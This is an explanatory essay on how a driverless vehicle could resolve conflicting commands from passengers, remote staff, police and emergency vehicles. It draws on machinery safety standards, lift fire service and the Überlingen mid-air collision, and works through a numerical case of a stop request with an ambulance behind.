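To compare commands, the vehicle must determine who issued each one, what proves the issuer's identity, what type of decision the command concerns, what the issuer asked for, and when the command was valid. The table describes four commands that a car might receive on one street.

| Issuer | Proof of identity | Type | Content | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | The button is inside the cabin | Strategic request | End the trip | Until the car stops or the passenger withdraws it |
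| Ambulance crew | Siren and lights | Tactical, backed by a legal duty | Make way | Until the ambulance has passed |
| Police officer | Uniform and position in the road | Tactical command | Drive through the junction | Until the officer gives another signal |
| Remote assistant | Company login | Tactical advice or command | Wait | Until the scene the assistant judged has changed |

A button press proves only that somebody is in the cabin, but that is enough for a stop request. The last column is harder to get right, because most commands don't expire after a fixed time. An officer's order to stop remains in force even if a bus hides the officer. A remote assistant's "wait" is based on a particular view of the road, which may be out of date a few seconds later. When "wait" expires, the ADS should decide again or ask again, and shouldn't treat the expiry as permission to go.

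### From commands to an action

A short algorithm can then turn the list of commands into an action:

1. Reject any command that its issuer has no authority to give.
2. Discard any command that has expired.
3. Check the remaining commands against safety limits.
4. If the commands that pass still conflict, apply the priority rule.
5. Act on the result.
6. Record what the vehicle did and why.

The ranking should also include the automated driving system's own plan, so that the vehicle has a fallback when every other command fails. If nothing passes the safety check, the vehicle has to take the least harmful option available.

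The safety check comes before the priority rule so that an unsafe command can't block a safe one that ranks lower. Suppose remote staff outrank passengers, and a remote assistant sends "proceed" while a cyclist is in the way and the passenger is asking to pull over at a free kerb. If the vehicle ranked the commands first, it would choose "proceed", find it unsafe and stay stopped in the lane. If it checks safety first, it rejects "proceed" and can pull over.

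A command that fails at step 1 may still contain useful information. A passenger has no authority to order the car to move forward, but if they shout "go, there's a lorry coming!", the ADS should check whether a lorry is approaching.

Step 4 also resolves many apparent conflicts. A vehicle can obey both "stop" and "make way" if there is space at the kerb, so it should look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both commands before choosing which one to ignore.

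For step 6, the EU regulation requires timestamps accurate to within one second, and the record must show the order of events that share a timestamp, which could matter a great deal in a dispute. But an ambulance at 80 km/h covers 22 metres in a second, so investigators might need finer timing to work out whether the car had room to stop. The record should also include the commands the car rejected and the step at which each one failed.

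The difficult part is choosing the priority rule, and other industries have had to choose one for their own machines.

### Emergency stops, robots and lifts

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops, requires a factory machine's emergency stop to override all other functions in every operating mode. After someone presses it, no start command may work on the stopped parts until a person deliberately resets the control, and the reset itself must not start the machine. The design must also let people press the button without having to consider the consequences first. EU law requires an emergency stop device on machinery, with two exceptions, according to the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)*.

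The ISO rule that an emergency stop overrides every other command may not suit a car, because ISO excludes machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A car in a live traffic lane may be more dangerous stopped than moving, since other vehicles could be approaching from behind at 80 km/h. ISO also requires that an emergency stop create no additional hazards and not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

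The standard allows a machine to be stopped either by cutting power to its moving parts immediately or by bringing it to a controlled halt and then cutting the power. A minimal risk manoeuvre resembles the controlled halt, which is the only sensible option for a car that still has to steer. The passenger can then press the button without thinking about traffic, because the ADS takes traffic into account. The ADS has to reassess the effects of a stop at every moment of the trip, whereas a factory designer can work them out in advance.

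Industrial robots offer a precedent for conflicts between on-site and remote commands. A technician programming a robot often stands within reach of its arm, holding a control unit called a teach pendant. Under the usual safety rule, no one else can start the robot while it is under the pendant's control, even from a computer in another room. Other people can still stop it using emergency stops elsewhere.

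The robot rule would suit a driverless shuttle at a bus stop. An attendant helping a wheelchair user up the ramp should be able to block every command to move off, including one from remote staff. The rule is less useful in traffic, because it relies on a stop from any source being harmless.

The ranking of commands can change in an emergency, as it does in lifts. In a typical American design, a key switch in the lobby or a smoke detector sends the lifts to an exit floor, and the passengers' buttons stop working. A firefighter can then take control of a lift by turning a key inside it. Calls from other floors have no effect, and the doors stay shut on arrival until the firefighter holds down a button, in case there is fire on the other side.

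In the first phase of a lift's fire service, a command from outside rightly overrides any from passengers, who might otherwise ride to the burning floor. In the second, a firefighter in the lift outranks everyone outside. This is probably the best working precedent for giving a person on board final authority, but the firefighter has training and a key, and a lift can't swerve into anyone's path.

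### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, on Germany's southern border. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, by the American aviation regulator (the FAA), reconstructs what happened.

Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. At high altitude, it gives a "traffic advisory" about 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach, so that the crew can look out and prepare. At about 35 seconds, it gives a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

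The air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone and moving between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system. A controller in Germany saw the danger and tried three times to phone Zurich but couldn't get through.

| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 seconds | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
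| 36 seconds | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing's crew obeyed |
| 29 seconds | The controller told the Tupolev again to descend |
| 19 seconds | The controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left |
| 13 seconds | The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent, but the controller was busy at the other screen |
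| 8 seconds | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, said that TCAS had issued a command to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot mentioned the climb command again five seconds before the collision, which killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

Both crews were following their own procedures. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, while the Boeing operator's manual ranked TCAS first. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but also stressed that pilots should follow TCAS when the two conflicted.

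The disagreement between the manuals was more dangerous than either ranking would have been alone, because either one would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had used it. The aircraft would have separated if both crews had followed TCAS. If both had followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, about 1,100 feet above the point of collision.

There was still a good reason to prefer TCAS: it continuously tracks an aircraft on a collision course, whereas a controller can mix up two aircraft or be looking at another screen. In January 2001, a controller in Japan had confused the flight numbers of two airliners and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed, even though their TCAS instruction was to climb and the other aircraft was descending on its own TCAS instruction. The pilots avoided a collision by sight, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured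 nine people.

In October 2002, German investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, to give resolution advisories priority over controllers. Its council adopted stronger rules in March 2003, effective 27 November that year. The British version, in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft. Until the pilot reports "clear of conflict", the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path and is not responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The pilot then goes back to following the controller.

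This priority rule is well made because it has a safety exception and a clear end, and it transfers responsibility along with authority. It also depends on the type of command. The ACAS II Bulletin, a European safety newsletter, explains that a traffic advisory does not entitle a pilot to depart from the controller's instructions.

However, pilots often fail to follow the rule. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data from nine million flight hours and classed only 38% of resolution advisories as followed. Compliance was higher after 12 seconds, but pilots still did not fly almost a third of the advisories correctly. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the controllers' and pilots' federations, reports that the aircraft moved in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents functions built into the autopilot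 and flight guidance as a way to improve this.

A driverless vehicle would apply its priority rule every time, whereas a human driver might be startled or argue. That consistency is an advantage when the rule is right, but the vehicle would follow the rule even in situations where it gives the wrong answer.

The Überlingen collision is weaker evidence that machines should generally outrank people. TCAS is designed only to prevent midair collisions, and it coordinates with a matching system on the other aircraft. A robotaxi usually has no such link to the ambulance behind it, so it has to predict what the ambulance driver will do.

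### Overriding a person only under grave risk

*Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks* (Atkins, 2009), a paper published by the engineering body SAE, proposes that a human operator keep ultimate authority until the vehicle encounters "grave risk". The automation would then override the operator, but only to restore a safe state.

Such a system must continually monitor the vehicle, predict the risk over the next few moments, and work out how to reduce it. If there is time, it warns the operator. It must then act "just-in-time", before the risk passes the grave threshold. The paper's case studies are an aircraft that is under control but about to fly into the ground, and one that has suffered damage or a failure. The paper also discusses ground vehicles.

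The longer a system leaves the driver in charge, the more it depends on its prediction being right. If a driver is heading for a wall at 50 km/h, a system that plans to brake at 4 m/s² has to take over 24 metres away, while one that plans to brake at 8 m/s² can wait until 12 metres. But if the road is wet and allows only 5 m/s², the car that waited until 12 metres will hit the wall at about 31 km/h.

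The proposal is appealing because the override is narrow and temporary, like the aviation rule. But like Inagaki and Sheridan's model, it concerns a person who is already in control. In a robotaxi it therefore fits better as the safety limit in step 3, where the vehicle accepts a person's command unless obeying it would create a grave risk. Someone then has to set a numerical threshold for "grave" that is low enough to block dangerous commands but high enough that the ADS can't refuse almost anything.

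### Four priority rules

The designated occupant can smell smoke or see that a passenger has collapsed, which is a reason to rank their commands first. This ranking fails when the occupant can't see the reason for a conflicting command, like lift passengers who don't know which floor is on fire. It also can't be applied to an empty vehicle.

Ranking remote staff's commands first lets one trained person use information from the whole fleet. It fails when that person is busy, mistaken or cut off, and the Zurich controller was both busy and mistaken. A robotaxi company can hire more staff than Zurich had that night, but they will still need seconds to look and think.

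Letting the most cautious command win works only if commands can be ranked by caution, and often they can't. At Überlingen, "climb" and "descend" were equally cautious, and the danger came from combining them. Designers would be tempted to label "stop" as the cautious command, which would give a veto to anyone who can issue it, including a prankster at the kerb.

The remaining option is to divide authority by type of decision. A passenger decides whether to end the trip, the ADS controls the driving, and remote staff help with manoeuvres the ADS can't resolve. An officer directing traffic has authority over all of them on how the vehicle moves through the scene. The draft UN guidance tends towards this division for remote staff. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes remote intervention as support for tactical functions while the ADS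 continues to do the whole driving task.

Dividing authority fails when a command involves both the trip and the driving. "Stop here" ends the trip, which is the passenger's decision, but it also picks a place to stop, which is part of the driving. Two companies could treat such a command differently, much as the two airlines did. It is probably best to give whoever is responsible for the driving authority over these commands, and to make every company divide authority in the same way.

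### A stop request with an ambulance behind

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when its passenger presses the stop button. An ambulance is 80 metres behind, travelling at 80 km/h. At the EU's normal ceiling of 4 m/s², the car stops in 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. If the ambulance does not brake, it reaches the car after:

- **if the car stops in its lane:** (80 + 24) metres ÷ 22.2 m/s = 4.7 seconds
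- **if the car keeps its speed:** 80 metres ÷ (22.2 − 13.9) m/s = 9.6 seconds

Stopping therefore halves the time available and leaves the ambulance driver 1.2 seconds from when the car stops until impact.

The ambulance driver will almost certainly brake. If the driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and also brakes at 4 m/s², the ambulance stops 9 metres short of the car. If the driver takes 2 seconds to react, the ambulance hits the car at about 15 km/h. Harder braking would avoid the collision, but it could injure a paramedic if one is standing in the back. Even without a crash, the ambulance has had to stop behind the car.

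"Stop" is not always the cautious command, because stopping makes the car less likely to hit something but can make it more likely to be hit.

If there is space at the side of the road, the car can do better by moving over before it stops. If it keeps its speed for the 4 seconds this takes and then brakes at 4 m/s², it stops 7.5 seconds after the passenger pressed the button, only 4 seconds later than if it had braked immediately. The ambulance passes it at 7.2 seconds without having to brake.

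Rules on stopping increasingly favour pulling over to the roadside. From July 2027, China's new mandatory standard will require certain automated systems in new vehicle types to aim for a roadside stop that doesn't obstruct traffic, and to stop in the lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The table below shows how the four priority rules would handle the stop request and three variations on it. It assumes that the passenger is the designated occupant, that the occupant's order to stop means "stop immediately", and that "stop" counts as the most cautious command.

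| Rule | Stop request only | An officer also waves the car on | The remote assistant also says "wait" | The passenger also reports a fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated occupant first | Stops in the lane | Stops in front of the officer | Stops in the lane | Stops in the lane |
| Remote staff first | No remote command, so no answer | Still no answer | Probably stops in the lane | No answer until staff respond |
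| Most cautious first | Stops in the lane | Stops in front of the officer | Stops in the lane | Stops in the lane |
| Authority divided by type | Moves over, then stops | Crosses the junction, moves over, then stops | Moves over, then stops | Moves over, stops and lets the passenger out |

A defender of the third rule could reply that the most cautious command is the one with the least expected harm, in which case the car should move over. That is a better rule, but the ADS would then choose by estimating harm, and the ranking of commands would have little effect on its choice.

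In this case, the grave-risk proposal would make authority over the car depend on an uncomfortably small difference in the ambulance driver's predicted reaction time. If the ADS predicts a reaction in 1.5 seconds, it predicts no crash and the passenger's order might stand, but at 2 seconds it predicts a crash and might step in.

Dividing authority does well in the table partly because the ADS is assumed to know about the ambulance. The siren detector tested by Sun and colleagues was reliable between 10 and 50 metres, and this ambulance starts 80 metres away. If the car brakes immediately, the ambulance comes within 50 metres after 2.3 seconds. By then the car has slowed to about 17 km/h in the middle of the lane and has 2.4 seconds left to get out of the way. If it had kept its speed while starting to move over, it would have had 6 seconds left. Unless the passenger's need is desperate, it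 makes sense for the car to start moving to the side before braking hard, even when the ADS hasn't detected a siren.

### An officer, a remote assistant and a fire

Now suppose that an officer at a junction 60 metres ahead is waving the car through, probably to clear the road for the ambulance. If the car obeyed the stop button immediately, it would halt 36 metres short of the junction, where it could block the ambulance. The car should still act on the passenger's request, but only after it has crossed the junction.

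If the junction is 20 metres wide, the car clears it after 5.8 seconds and takes another 4 seconds to move over. It is out of the way at 9.8 seconds, just after the ambulance would have caught up with it. The ambulance has to slow down slightly, and the car stops for the passenger after about 13 seconds, so neither is delayed much.

In the next variation, the remote assistant tells a moving car to "wait". This is probably the answer to an earlier question, such as whether to overtake a van, so the car should hold off overtaking but still make way for the ambulance. If it took "wait" as an order to brake, it would be applying the answer to a situation the assistant hadn't seen.

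The case is harder if the car has already stopped behind the van. The ambulance then arrives in 3.6 seconds, and an assistant who needs five seconds to look and answer can't withdraw the "wait" in time. The siren should therefore end the command, and the ADS should check again for a safe way to move. It may not find one, since it presumably asked for help because it was unsure. If it finds none, the car stays where it is, but the record should give the lack of a safe path as the reason, not the expired instruction.

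Finally, suppose the passenger reports a fire while the ambulance is still approaching. Assume, with invented numbers, that stopping in the lane carries a 5% chance of a serious crash and that each extra second in the smoke raises the chance of serious injury by 0.5 percentage points. Moving over first takes four seconds and adds 2 points, so it is still safer than stopping in the lane. Driving to a lay-by takes half a minute and adds 15 points, which is much worse. Under these assumptions, delaying the stop to get out of the lane reduces the total risk only if it takes less than ten seconds.

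Because of the fire, the car shouldn't go as far as it normally would to find a good place to stop, and a rough stop on the verge is acceptable. If there is no space at the side within about ten seconds, the car should stop in the lane with its hazard lights on. If it can reach the side, it should first unlock the doors away from the traffic, so that a passenger escaping the smoke doesn't step in front of the ambulance.
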